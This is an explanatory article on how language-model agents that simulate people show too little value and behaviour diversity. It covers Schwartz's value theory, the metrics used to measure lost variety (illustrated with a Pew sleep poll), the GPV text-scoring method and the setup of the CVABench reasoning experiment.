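# Behavioural rigidity in language-model agents: narrow value profiles and missing human diversity

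## Simulated people and the diversity of human values

Behavioural rigidity is the tendency of AI agents that imitate people to keep to a narrow, stereotyped range of values or actions where real people would vary. Researchers instruct a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer in turn as each of many different people, then study the answers roughly as they would a human population's. When the imitated people resemble one another more than real people do, the study misses disagreement and unusual choices, even if it gets the average right.

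Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, illustrate the problem by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, play a city-dwelling IT professional. They scored the character's values at 0.9 for Self-Direction, which is high, and between 0.2 and 0.6 for Hedonism. The character has spent a long day debugging in a chair, has eaten chips for lunch and a heavy burger for dinner, and feels groggy and stressed. The model had to choose between the gym, a late-night meal, going home to sleep, and a bar with friends that evening. Over 100 trials, it chose the gym almost every time when Hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and still 93% of the time at 0.6.

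Zhang and colleagues collected no human answers to this question. They appeal to the common-sense view that tired people, even self-directed ones, often rest, and they call the example preliminary. It is hard to believe that 93 in 100 exhausted programmers would go and exercise, but that is an intuition, and testing it would require asking people with these two scores about the same evening. The prompt's emphasis on sitting still and greasy food also favours the gym. The printed prompt doesn't specify a scale either, so a Hedonism score of 0.6 could mean a moderate liking for pleasure (on a scale from 0 to 1) or a fairly strong one (on the scale from −1 to 1 used in the rest of the paper).

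### How researchers build a simulated population

A simulated population is a set of model-generated respondents or agents meant to stand for a group of real people. To make one, a researcher writes a persona for each respondent, describing the age, politics, traits and history of the person the language model should act as. The researcher then puts a question or situation to the model under each persona and pools the answers into averages and percentages, as a pollster would. Usually one model answers for every respondent and only the persona changes, so any habit of that model turns up throughout the population.

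Those habits come from two phases of training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, and adjust it when it predicts badly. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in the style of almost any writer, but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, then using preferences or rewards to raise the probability of answers people like. In *Position*, a review of the whole method, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the sameness of model output to both next-token prediction and the pursuit of what users prefer.

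A trained model produces a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one. Sampling temperature controls that draw. If an option has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model at temperature 1 assigns a probability of 0.93 to the gym and splits the remaining 0.07 evenly among the other three options for the evening. At temperature 2, the gym's probability falls to about 0.68. At temperature 0.5 it rises to 0.998, and near zero the model picks the gym every time. A higher temperature therefore yields more varied answers, but the added variation is random. The same persona may go to the gym on one run and to the bar on the next, and nothing about the persona explains the change. Much human variety comes instead from stable differences between people, as when one person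 likes the gym and goes every week while a colleague with the same job never goes.

Personas range from a single line ("You are a 40-year old Hispanic man") to many pages. A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's data, so researchers can check its answers against that person's. Anthis and colleagues describe a large example in which Park and colleagues interviewed a US-representative sample of 1,052 people for one to two hours each and put each transcript in a prompt. The twins predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Park and colleagues used this baseline because people don't always give the same answer twice. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a twin that does 85% as well matches about 68% of them. Researchers can't check an invented persona this way because it has no real counterpart. They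 can only compare a whole population of such personas with a human population.

Researchers hope that simulated respondents will spare them some of the cost of surveys and the trouble of finding a representative sample. They also want to test things they cannot easily try with people, such as a large policy change. In social simulations, the agents share a world and react to one another. In product tests, they stand in for customers. Zhang and colleagues set a similar task, in which the agent receives a real reviewer's past Yelp reviews and has to write that person's review and star rating of another business. Anthis and colleagues think simulated people can already be used, with caution, in pilot and exploratory studies.

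How much a lack of variety matters depends on the use. In the largest test that Anthis and colleagues report, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments on representative American samples. It predicted 91% of the variation in their average effects after a correction for measurement error. That is impressive, but a population of near-identical respondents could in principle score just as well, because an average effect doesn't show how much individuals vary around it. A firm with a product that 8% of customers would love and the rest would ignore needs to know about that variation.

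### Schwartz's ten values

To show that simulated people differ too little, researchers need a way to measure the differences. For values, they mostly use the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His *Basic Human Values* describes values as the criteria by which people judge actions, people and events, and distinguishes ten that people in all cultures recognise. An early statement of the theory, *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994), rested on 97 samples from 44 countries. The definitions in the table are shortened from *Values and economic performance across European welfare state regimes*, a study based on the European Social Survey.

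| Value | What it is about | Place on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Direction | thinking and choosing for oneself, creating, exploring | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by society's standards of competence | self-enhancement |
| Power | status, control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
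| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self | conservation |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |

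The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, a person who seeks novelty usually also likes to choose for herself, and across a sample the two scores rise together. Values on opposite sides conflict, so someone who scores high on one tends to score lower on the other. Two main conflicts organise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both, and that narrower conflicts, such as Power against Universalism or Tradition against Hedonism, are nearly as widespread.

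*The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (2018) places Hedonism between openness and self-enhancement on Schwartz's circle because it shares elements of both. Hedonism is therefore close to Self-Direction, and someone like the IT worker, who scores high on one and moderately on the other, is not torn between them. Schwartz's definition of Self-Direction also doesn't suggest going to a gym. In Zhang and colleagues' sample answer, the character wants to regain a sense of control through structure and exercise. That sounds like self-discipline, which Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, list under Conformity, on the far side of the circle. GPT-4o may have taken "self-direction" in its everyday sense, in which case part of the apparent rigidity in this example comes from misreading the label.

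Psychologists measure the ten values in people with questionnaires. Schwartz introduces four in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The original version has 40 items, the European Social Survey version has 21, and a 57-item version measures a later, finer list of 19 values. Because some people rate everything high, researchers often subtract each person's average rating across all items from that person's value scores. The resulting profile shows how important each value is to that person relative to the others.

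These instruments have known weaknesses. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews attempts to confirm that the 21-item version works the same way in different countries. Analysts could distinguish only seven values, after merging some neighbours on the circle. They could not establish that country averages are comparable even for those seven. A gap between the Polish and Portuguese averages may therefore partly reflect differences in how people read the items.

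### How much people differ, and where

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much values differ between countries and how much people within a country share them. They used three datasets, each with its own measure of values: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359) and representative samples from 62 countries in the World Values Survey (84,887). They found more consensus than disagreement between countries. Values concerning autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high everywhere, and only Conformity fitted the pattern expected of a value that national culture instils in people.

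Hanel and colleagues, citing Fischer and Schwartz, report that country of origin explains on average only 2 to 12% of the variance (the usual measure of spread) in individuals' values. The other 88 to 98% lies within countries, meaning that it comes from differences between people in the same country rather than differences between country averages. Careless answers inflate the within-country part, so the true share explained by country is probably somewhat larger, but it would have to be very much larger to change this overall pattern. Even at 12%, the typical distance from the average within a single country is about 94% (the square root of 0.88) of that in the pooled sample of all countries.

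Hanel and colleagues note that people in more than 50 countries, on average, rank Benevolence, Universalism and Self-Direction highest and Tradition and Power lowest. Individuals in every country still vary widely around this common order. For this reason, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object to describing a culture by its average member and propose describing it by how often each ordering of values occurs among its people.

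A simulated person's nationality accounts for only a few per cent of the variance in human values. The rest has to come from other details in the persona or from whatever the model fills in. A simulated Brazil whose members all held the average Brazilian values would reproduce the small part of human diversity that lies between countries but lose nearly all the variation within them.

People who share a value also act on it in different ways. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, most of them students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value matters and what people do in them. The answers differed between countries and varied a good deal within each one. In a second study, 677 participants could still match behaviours to the values behind them, even behaviours that only participants from another country had mentioned. So one value leads to many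 actions, and people recognise more of them than they think of unprompted. An agent with an entirely realistic value profile could still be rigid if it turned each value into the same action every time.

### What "rigidity" refers to

Rigidity covers failures that need different tests. One is that a single agent acts the same way in situations where a person would adapt. For example, a programmer who sleeps after an exhausting Tuesday may well go to a bar on Friday. To detect this failure, a researcher has to keep the persona fixed and change the situation. Zhang and colleagues kept their IT worker's evening the same and changed his Hedonism score, so their example cannot show whether the agent would have behaved differently on another day.

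Psychologists expect a person's priorities to stay stable when the topic changes, so steady values are not in themselves a defect. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simulated personas are stable in this way. In the study, 21 models played 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction and, separately, 50 real-world personas. Each character first exchanged a few messages on an unrelated topic (grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess) and then answered the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. For every value, Kovač and colleagues ranked the characters after each topic and correlated the rankings, so that 1 would mean an unchanged order. The best model reached 0.43 with the Tolkien characters and 0.50 with the real-world personas. With no role to play, the same model's own ranking of the ten values was much steadier across topics, at 0.84, but that correlation measures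 something else and is not directly comparable. The personas' values were too changeable where people's are stable, which is nearly the opposite of rigidity. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and later ones may well hold a role better.

Variance collapse is a failure of a population of agents, in which agents with different personas act or score too much alike. The IT worker example fits this category best, because characters with quite different Hedonism scores all went to the gym. Anthis and colleagues recount a clearer case, with human data for comparison, in which Gao and colleagues had language models play a game. A player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. The models almost always named 19 or 20, while human players' choices covered a much wider range, with a median of 17.

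The models' choices in that game were also too high on average, which is a separate failure from a lack of diversity. Value polarisation means that the average value score of a simulated population is closer to an end of the scale than the human average (the term has nothing to do with political camps). If human scores for Stimulation vary widely around 0.1, a simulated population whose scores vary just as widely around 0.5 is polarised but has kept its diversity. An analyst who knows the human average can correct it by subtracting 0.4 from every score. A population in which everyone scores 0.1 has the right average but can't be corrected this way, because the data no longer contain the differences between its members. Zhang and colleagues report polarisation and spread separately in their main experiment, where longer reasoning about values made both worse on average. When defining their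 measure of spread, however, they use "value polarization" and "behavioral rigidity" almost interchangeably.

Matching the spread of human answers is not enough, because agents that answer at random can vary as widely as people do. Zhang and colleagues also count a spread wider than the human one as a failure, since they take it as a sign that the agents are unstable and lack consistent traits.

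## How the loss of diversity is measured

One survey question illustrates most of the ways to measure lost diversity. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults how often they have trouble falling asleep and compared their answers with those of a simulated population.

| Answer | Code | US adults (%) | Synthetic respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1 | 6 | 0 |
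| Most days | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Some days | 3 | 36 | 77 |
| Rarely | 4 | 33 | 21 |
| Never | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The percentages are Pew's findings. Both columns add up to 99 because of rounding, so each was rescaled to add up to 100 before any measures were calculated from them.

### Average and spread

With the answers coded from 1 to 5, the averages nearly agree, at 3.27 for people and 3.20 for the synthetic respondents. The spread is another matter. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean,

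$$\sigma^2=\sum_i p_i\,(x_i-\mu)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of respondents who give answer $x_i$ and $\mu$ is the mean. It comes to 1.05 for people and 0.18 for the synthetic respondents, a variance ratio of about 0.17. Zhang and colleagues write the same comparison as a percentage deviation,

$$\text{Var\%}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sim}}-\sigma^2_{\text{human}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{human}}}\times 100,$$

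which is −83% for the sleep question. Zero means that the simulated population varies exactly as much as people do, and a negative number means variance collapse.

The loss looks smaller when a study reports the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For the same data, the standard deviation is 42% of the human value, while the variance is 17%. Zhang and colleagues print one set of averages twice, once as percentage deviations in variance and once as ratios of standard deviations. The numbers are identical except that 100 has been subtracted from the deviations, so one label must be wrong. On Benevolence, their role-play agents, which see a user's history and act as that user, reach 25% of the human figure. The agents therefore keep a quarter of the human variance if this is a ratio of variances, but only about 6% if it is a ratio of standard deviations.

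Averaging over several values can also hide large errors. The role-play agents' average over all ten values is 110% of the human figure, but the individual figures range from 25% for Benevolence to 251% for Achievement. The agents are far too uniform on some values and far too varied on others, and these errors largely cancel in the average. If the figures are standard deviations, squaring them before averaging raises the reported surplus from 10% to 66%.

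Variance also depends on how the analyst codes the answers. Coding them 1 to 5 treats the step from "every day" to "most days" as equal to the step from "rarely" to "never". If the analyst instead uses estimated nights per week, say 7, 5, 2, ½ and 0, the variance ratio for the sleep question falls from 17% to 12%. The conclusion holds under both codings here, but it might not on a question where the two populations are closer.

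A more serious weakness is that variance measures how far apart the answers are and ignores how many different answers there are. If half the synthetic respondents had said "every day" and the other half "never", their variance would be 4, nearly four times the human figure, in a population with only two kinds of people. The inverse Simpson index catches this. It turns the percentages into an effective number of answer options,

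$$E=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 5 when all five answers are equally common. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use it to find the questions on which individual differences disappear. On the sleep question, people use about 3.6 effective options and the synthetic respondents about 1.5. The split between "every day" and "never" would score 2. The index has the opposite blind spot to variance, since it ignores the order of the answers: a population divided between "some days" and "rarely" also scores 2. Pew uses a cruder count, the share of questions on which at least one option attracts nobody.

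For value polarisation, Zhang and colleagues compare the size of the two averages on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$|\mu_{\text{sim}}|-|\mu_{\text{human}}|.$$

A positive result means that the simulated average lies further from the neutral middle than the human average does. For the sleep question, the answers are recoded as −2 to 2 so that the middle answer is zero, which gives averages of 0.27 for people and 0.20 for the synthetic respondents. The difference is −0.07, so the synthetic respondents are slightly less extreme on average, and the question shows variance collapse without polarisation.

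Because the formula ignores signs, it can miss a large error. If people average 0.3 on a value and the agents average −0.3, the formula gives zero even though the agents lean the opposite way. The ordinary shift in the mean, $\mu_{\text{sim}}-\mu_{\text{human}}$, would be −0.6. Averaging over values also hides errors. For the role-play agents, Zhang and colleagues report an average difference in extremeness of 0.017, but some values became more extreme and others less, and the typical size of the change, ignoring direction, is 0.056.

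### Distance between two sets of answers

Other measures compare the two sets of percentages as wholes. The simplest is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

Total variation is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two polls to match. On the sleep question it is 0.41, so about 41% of the synthetic respondents would have to change their answer, nearly all of them from "some days". Total variation does not measure how large each change is, so a respondent who should have said "rarely" counts the same as one who should have said "never".

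Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each poll with the average of the two, $m_i=(p_i+q_i)/2$:

$$JSD=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

Suppose someone flips a coin to choose one of the two polls, then picks a respondent from it at random. The divergence is how much information, in bits, that respondent's answer gives on average about which poll was chosen. It is 0 if the polls are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. An answer of "never" identifies the poll, because no synthetic respondent gave it, whereas "rarely" is weak evidence either way. For the sleep question, the divergence is about 0.20 bits. Some analysts use natural logarithms, which gives 0.14, and some report the square root, which gives 0.44 or 0.37 depending on the logarithm. The same two polls can therefore produce four different figures, so it is risky to compare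 results across studies without checking the formula.

Divergence can also be small when a model's answers have lost all variety. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models repeat an unpublished 2010 Korean survey about buying instant noodles under 12 promotions. On the yes-or-no question of whether to buy any, four models predicted a purchase under every promotion. Their divergence from the human answers was only 0.025, because people said yes about 95% of the time (a rate implied by the models' average error of 0.048). Moon and colleagues rightly warn that such small numbers reflect the narrow range of a yes-or-no answer and do not show that the models imitate people well.

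Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the answers are. If each answer is a heap of sand, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row of heaps into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the number of steps it travels. For answers in order, with equal steps between them, it is

$$W=\sum_i |P_i-Q_i|,$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of each population that give answer $i$ or a lower one. The sleep question gives 0.58, meaning that the average synthetic respondent would have to move a little more than half a step. This measure needs answers with a natural order. It suits the number of packets bought, for example, but not the brand, and Moon and colleagues accordingly use Wasserstein distance for quantity and Jensen-Shannon divergence for brand.

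None of these three distances distinguishes a loss of spread from a shift in the average. On a scale with more steps, a simulated population with the same spread as the human one but an average 0.58 steps too high would have the same Wasserstein distance as Pew's synthetic respondents on the sleep question. A study of lost variety therefore has to report a measure of spread alongside any distance.

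### Differences between groups

A simulated population may keep some variety but arrange it by stereotype, with members of one group all answering alike. To detect this, researchers compute the share of the variance that group membership explains,

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_g w_g(\mu_g-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $w_g$ is the share of the population in group $g$ and $\mu_g$ is that group's average. Xiao and colleagues compute it for each question and each attribute, such as gender or political ideology. A share above the human one means that the model treats personas more as members of a group than people's own answers would justify. Country of origin, with its 2 to 12% of the variance in human values, is an example of how small these shares usually are.

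This measure is easy to misread because it rises when members of a group become more alike, even if the difference between groups stays the same. As a hypothetical example, if men and women were equally numerous in both sleep polls and men's average answer were 0.4 steps higher in both, the variance between the sexes would be 0.04 in each poll. That would be 4% of the human variance but 22% of the synthetic variance, because the synthetic answers vary much less within each sex. The model would look more than five times as stereotyped even though it reproduced the difference between men and women exactly. Reporting the between-group and within-group variances separately avoids this confusion.

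Cohen's $d$, another common measure, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It reacts in the same way, rising from 0.4 for people to 1.1 for the synthetic respondents in the same imaginary example. Xiao and colleagues note that human groups typically differ by 0.1 to 0.5 on the major personality traits and that psychologists call a value of 2 "huge". A very large $d$ in a simulated population can come from groups that lie too far apart, from members who are too similar, or from both. A low $R^2$ is also ambiguous, because it is consistent with both a population of real individuals and one that answers at random.

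### Whole profiles

Two populations can have the same distribution of answers to every question and still differ in how individuals combine those answers. For instance, few people score high on both Stimulation and Security, but a simulated population could match the human spread on each while the two scores vary independently. Researchers therefore treat each respondent as a point in a space with one dimension per question, and compare the two clouds of points. Xiao and colleagues do this with a 44-question personality test, comparing 2,058 Americans with 1,144 personas from each model.

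The first property they measure is Coverage. Around each person, draw a ball just large enough to reach that person's $k$-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one simulated respondent:

$$\text{Cov}=\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\operatorname{dist}(x_j,X_g)\le r_k(x_j)\right].$$

Here $x_j$ is one of the $N_h$ people, $\operatorname{dist}(x_j,X_g)$ is the distance from $x_j$ to the nearest simulated respondent, and $r_k(x_j)$ is the radius of the ball. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Low Coverage means the simulation has no respondents in whole regions of human personality.

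Coverage comes from research on image generators. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced it because earlier measures were overly sensitive to outliers, sometimes failed to detect that a kind of image had disappeared, and could give two identical distributions a low score. However, the ball around a real respondent counts as covered even if it contains only one simulated respondent. Coverage can therefore be high when most of the simulated population is tightly clustered and a few members are widely scattered.

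Xiao and colleagues give the human population a Coverage of 1.00, but this is the wrong target for a model because it is true by construction. They compare the human sample with itself, and a person's nearest neighbour can never be further away than the $k$-th nearest. A fairer reference is the score of a fresh sample of 1,144 people. The ball around each of the original 2,058 people extends to that person's $k$-th nearest neighbour. It contains no one from the fresh sample only if the $k$ points nearest its centre, from both samples together, all belong to the original sample. The chance of that is about $0.64^k$, so the fresh sample would score about 0.73 for $k=3$ and 0.89 for $k=5$. The best of their models reached 0.80, so whether it falls short depends on $k$.

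Clustering needs a separate measure, the Hopkins statistic, which Brian Hopkins and John Skellam devised in 1954 to study how plants are spaced. Scatter pins at random over the region that the simulated respondents occupy, and measure the distance from each pin $z_t$ to the nearest respondent. Then pick the same number of respondents $x_t$ and measure the distance from each to its own nearest neighbour. The statistic is

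$$H=\frac{\sum_t \operatorname{dist}(z_t,X_g)}{\sum_t \operatorname{dist}(z_t,X_g)+\sum_t \operatorname{dist}(x_t,X_g)}.$$

If the respondents form a few tight clusters, most randomly placed points land far from any respondent, while each respondent has a close neighbour, and $H$ approaches 1. If the respondents are randomly scattered, the two kinds of distance are similar and $H$ is about 0.5. Regular spacing pushes $H$ towards 0. Human respondents have an $H$ of 0.57 on the personality test, slightly more clustered than random, so a simulation should match that value. The Hopkins statistic for a simulation uses only the simulated respondents, so it does not measure whether they lie near the human ones.

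The remaining measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates in how many independent directions respondents differ from those around them. Imagine a ball growing around one respondent. If the population lies along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a flat sheet it quadruples them, and in $d$ dimensions it multiplies them by $2^d$. The estimate works back from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

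$$\widehat{\text{LID}}=-\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

When $k$ is large, the average logarithm is close to −1 for points spread evenly on a line, so the formula gives 1, and close to −½ for points on a sheet, so it gives 2. Xiao and colleagues find a value of 14.4 for people's answers to the 44 questions. A simulated population might score far lower if, say, a persona's position on a scale from "agreeable" to "disagreeable" determined most of its answers. Coverage alone can miss this. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a curved line that winds through the cloud of human points and reaches a Coverage of 0.89, although the points on it differ in only one respect.

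### The right variety in the wrong people

A program without a language model could imitate the sleep poll by ignoring each persona and drawing an answer at random, with chances of 6, 14, 36, 33 and 10 in 99. With enough respondents, its variance ratio would be 1, its effective number of options 3.6, and all three distances close to zero, even though its answers would not reflect who sleeps badly.

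Comparing whole profiles gives some protection, because answers drawn separately for each question do not combine the way people's answers do. Xiao and colleagues found that a role-play model, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored very well on two of the three measures, with a Hopkins statistic of 0.50 and a dimensionality of 22.3. Its answers varied widely, but hardly any of them resembled a person's, and its Coverage was only 0.06.

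Asking the same persona several times is a more direct test for noise. Xiao and colleagues had each persona introduce itself three times and measured features of the text such as length and vocabulary. The intraclass correlation then estimates how much of the variation comes from differences between personas:

$$ICC=\frac{MS_{\text{between}}-MS_{\text{within}}}{MS_{\text{between}}+(n-1)\,MS_{\text{within}}}.$$

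$MS_{\text{between}}$ is the mean square between personas, $MS_{\text{within}}$ is the mean square among repeats of the same persona, and $n$ is the number of repeats. MiniMax-M2-Her scored 0.17, so about 83% of its variation was random. Stability doesn't prove quality, since the most stable model in the test, which scored 0.51, also wrote the most formulaic introductions.

A simulated population can be stable and have perfectly human profiles but still be useless. If the complete questionnaires of 2,058 real people were assigned at random to the personas, the retired teacher might always give the student's answers. The variance, the distances, Coverage, the Hopkins statistic and the dimensionality would all match the human values exactly, and the personas would pass the repeated-question test. $R^2$ would indicate a problem, because shuffling removes the real differences between groups.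 The only complete check is to compare each simulated person with the real person it stands for, which requires digital twins. For invented personas, Xiao and colleagues instead use a rank correlation between the trait level in the persona (low, neutral or high) and the trait score in the answers. This shows whether the model follows the instruction, but the correlation can be very high even if the model makes every "high" persona an extreme case.

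### Scoring values from text

Answers about sleep are already numbers, but a person or a tool has to identify the values in a restaurant review from its text. Zhang and colleagues use Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), a method from *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

GPV cuts a person's writing into pieces of about 250 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then extracts short statements that reveal what the writer cares about, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A smaller model, which Ye and colleagues trained from Meta's Llama-3-8B, classifies whether each statement is relevant to each of Schwartz's ten values and, if so, whether it supports or opposes that value. The statement's score is the probability of "support" minus the probability of "oppose", so it lies between −1 and 1. Statements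 that are irrelevant or unclear get no score. A person's score on a value is the average of their statements' scores on that value.

The individual steps work fairly well. On 200 questionnaire items about values it had not been trained on, the smaller model judged relevance correctly 90% of the time and direction 91.5%, better than GPT-4 Turbo on both. Four graduate students checked 88 extracted statements against three criteria and accepted 88 to 96% of them on each.

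It is much less clear whether the final scores measure a person's values. Ye and colleagues applied GPV to 791 blogs and report that 86.6% of the individual statement scores point in the same direction as the blogger's average. They call this stability, but it is internal consistency, because the average is built from those same statements and nothing was measured again at a later date. In their counts, statements about nine of the values mostly support the value, and statements about Conformity mostly oppose it. Calculating from those counts, a rule that assumed this pattern for every blogger would agree with 84.5% of the statements, so knowing who the blogger is adds only about two percentage points.

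Ye and colleagues also compared GPV with the Personal Values Dictionary, an older tool that counts words associated with each value. If both tools measured the same thing, a blogger who scored high on Power with one would also score high with the other. The correlations between the two tools' scores for the same value range from 0.0004 for Power to 0.14 for Achievement. Ye and colleagues describe these as weak but in the expected direction, and give an example in which the dictionary plainly mis-scores a text by counting found money as a sign of Power. The dictionary may be mostly at fault, but if so, agreement with it can't count as evidence for GPV.

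The way the values relate to one another is better evidence. In the blogs, GPV's scores roughly reproduce Schwartz's circle, though Conservation is oddly far from the rest. Ye and colleagues suggest that the scoring model learned in training which values go together. This also weakens the evidence, because some of the circle may come from the scorer and not from the bloggers. A direct test would have the bloggers fill in one of Schwartz's questionnaires, but Ye and colleagues do not report one. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless credit GPV with better stability and validity than human self-reports, although Ye's study compared it with questionnaires filled in by 17 language models, not by people.

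Zhang and colleagues call their human data "ground truth". The reviews, comments and visits are real, but the human value scores are two language models' interpretations of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GPV may carry biases, but argue that human behaviour remains the final reference, which prevents a loop in which one model is used to validate another's biases. This is true for star ratings and places visited, but only partly true for value profiles, because language models also produced the human scores used as the reference.

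Measurement errors distort a comparison between human and simulated text mainly when they affect the two unequally. Language models tend to write clearer, more complete sentences than people on Reddit, so if GPV scores tidy text with more confidence, the agents' scores will look more extreme because of style. The amount of text matters too, because averaging over more statements removes more noise. Suppose the true variance is 0.02 among people and also among agents, and each statement adds random error with a variance of 0.2. With 5 statements per person, the measured human variance is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, and with 20 statements per agent, the measured agent variance is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The agents would appear half as diverse as the people even though the true variances are equal. These numbers are invented, but the role-play agents' reviews did differ markedly from the real ones in length.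 Scoring the same number of statements from each person and agent would remove most of this problem.

### How much people differ from themselves

Each of these measures needs a reference point, because two human samples never agree exactly. In the split-half method, the researcher randomly splits the human respondents in half, computes the measure between the halves, and repeats this many times. The result is the distance expected from chance alone. On the sleep question, two random samples of 1,000 people would have a total variation distance of about 0.03, and two samples of 100 about 0.10 (both calculated from Pew's human percentages). The synthetic poll's distance of 0.41 is far larger than either.

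Small samples can differ considerably by chance. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) sensibly include agreement among human experts in their evaluation of simulated cybersecurity professionals, but they had only six experts. Two random groups of six people would differ by about 0.39 on the sleep question, almost as much as Pew's human and synthetic respondents do. Giarimpampa and colleagues also ask each model ten times and take the median on rating questions, whereas each expert answered once. The median removes random variation from the simulated answers only, which may partly explain the reduced variance they report.

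Test-retest data, collected by asking the same people again later, show how well a perfect twin could do, as in Park and colleagues' test of interview-based twins. They also help in interpreting a variance ratio. Human answers contain some random error, from moods, slips and misread questions, which adds to the measured spread. If the answers from two occasions correlate at 0.8, about a fifth of the variance is random error. A simulation that gave every person's stable answer, without this error, would then have a variance ratio of 0.8. A deviation of −20% could therefore reflect either missing diversity or just the absence of random error, but the absence of random error could not plausibly explain a deviation of −83%.

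Artificial populations are also useful reference points. Moon and colleagues compare their models with a population in which everybody gives the average human answer, and with one in which all possible answers are equally common. The same comparison works for the sleep question, where everybody in the first population would answer "some days".

| Measure (arithmetic from Pew's percentages) | Pew's synthetic poll | Everybody says "some days" | Each answer equally common |
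|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 0.17 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Shift in the mean | −0.07 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Effective options (people: 3.6) | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total variation | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

By all three distances, choosing uniformly at random among the five answers would have matched Americans' responses about sleep better than the synthetic poll did. The synthetic poll was closer only on the average.

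Moon and colleagues add a more demanding baseline, which pools the human answers from all 12 promotions and predicts that same mixture every time. Its predictions have a realistic spread but don't vary with the promotion. The best model beat this baseline on the choice of brand, with a divergence of 0.014 against 0.074, but no model beat it on the number of packets bought. The pooled answers had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.64 packets from the real ones, while the closest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.47 packets away.

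## What happens when agents reason about their values

Developers of human-like agents often have the agent compare how well several options fit its character's values before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach against records of real people and found that the more rounds of thinking their agents went through, the more alike the agents' values became on average. One might have expected such reasoning to make a simulated person less mechanical, because someone who weighs pleasure against health can decide differently on different days.

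### The CVABench experiment

CVABench, a benchmark built by Zhang and colleagues, holds more than 1.1 million records of the behaviour of 15,571 people. They comprise 4,924 Yelp reviewers, 5,640 Reddit users and 5,007 users of Foursquare, an app for recording the places one visits. Nobody appears in more than one group, and Foursquare supplies 871,000 of the records. An agent receives part of one person's history and has to produce that person's next review and star rating, next comment in a Reddit thread, or next place visited and length of stay. Zhang and colleagues set aside a tenth of the people, about 1,560, for evaluation. The agents discussed here all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

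The prompt for a reasoning agent also contains the person's value profile, with scores from −1 to 1. The agent first writes one action, such as a café review. In each round of reasoning, the model writes two more reviews, scores all three for how well they satisfy the value profile, and keeps only the highest-scoring one. After $T$ rounds, the model has written $2T+1$ reviews. Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds. With zero rounds, the agent keeps its first review.

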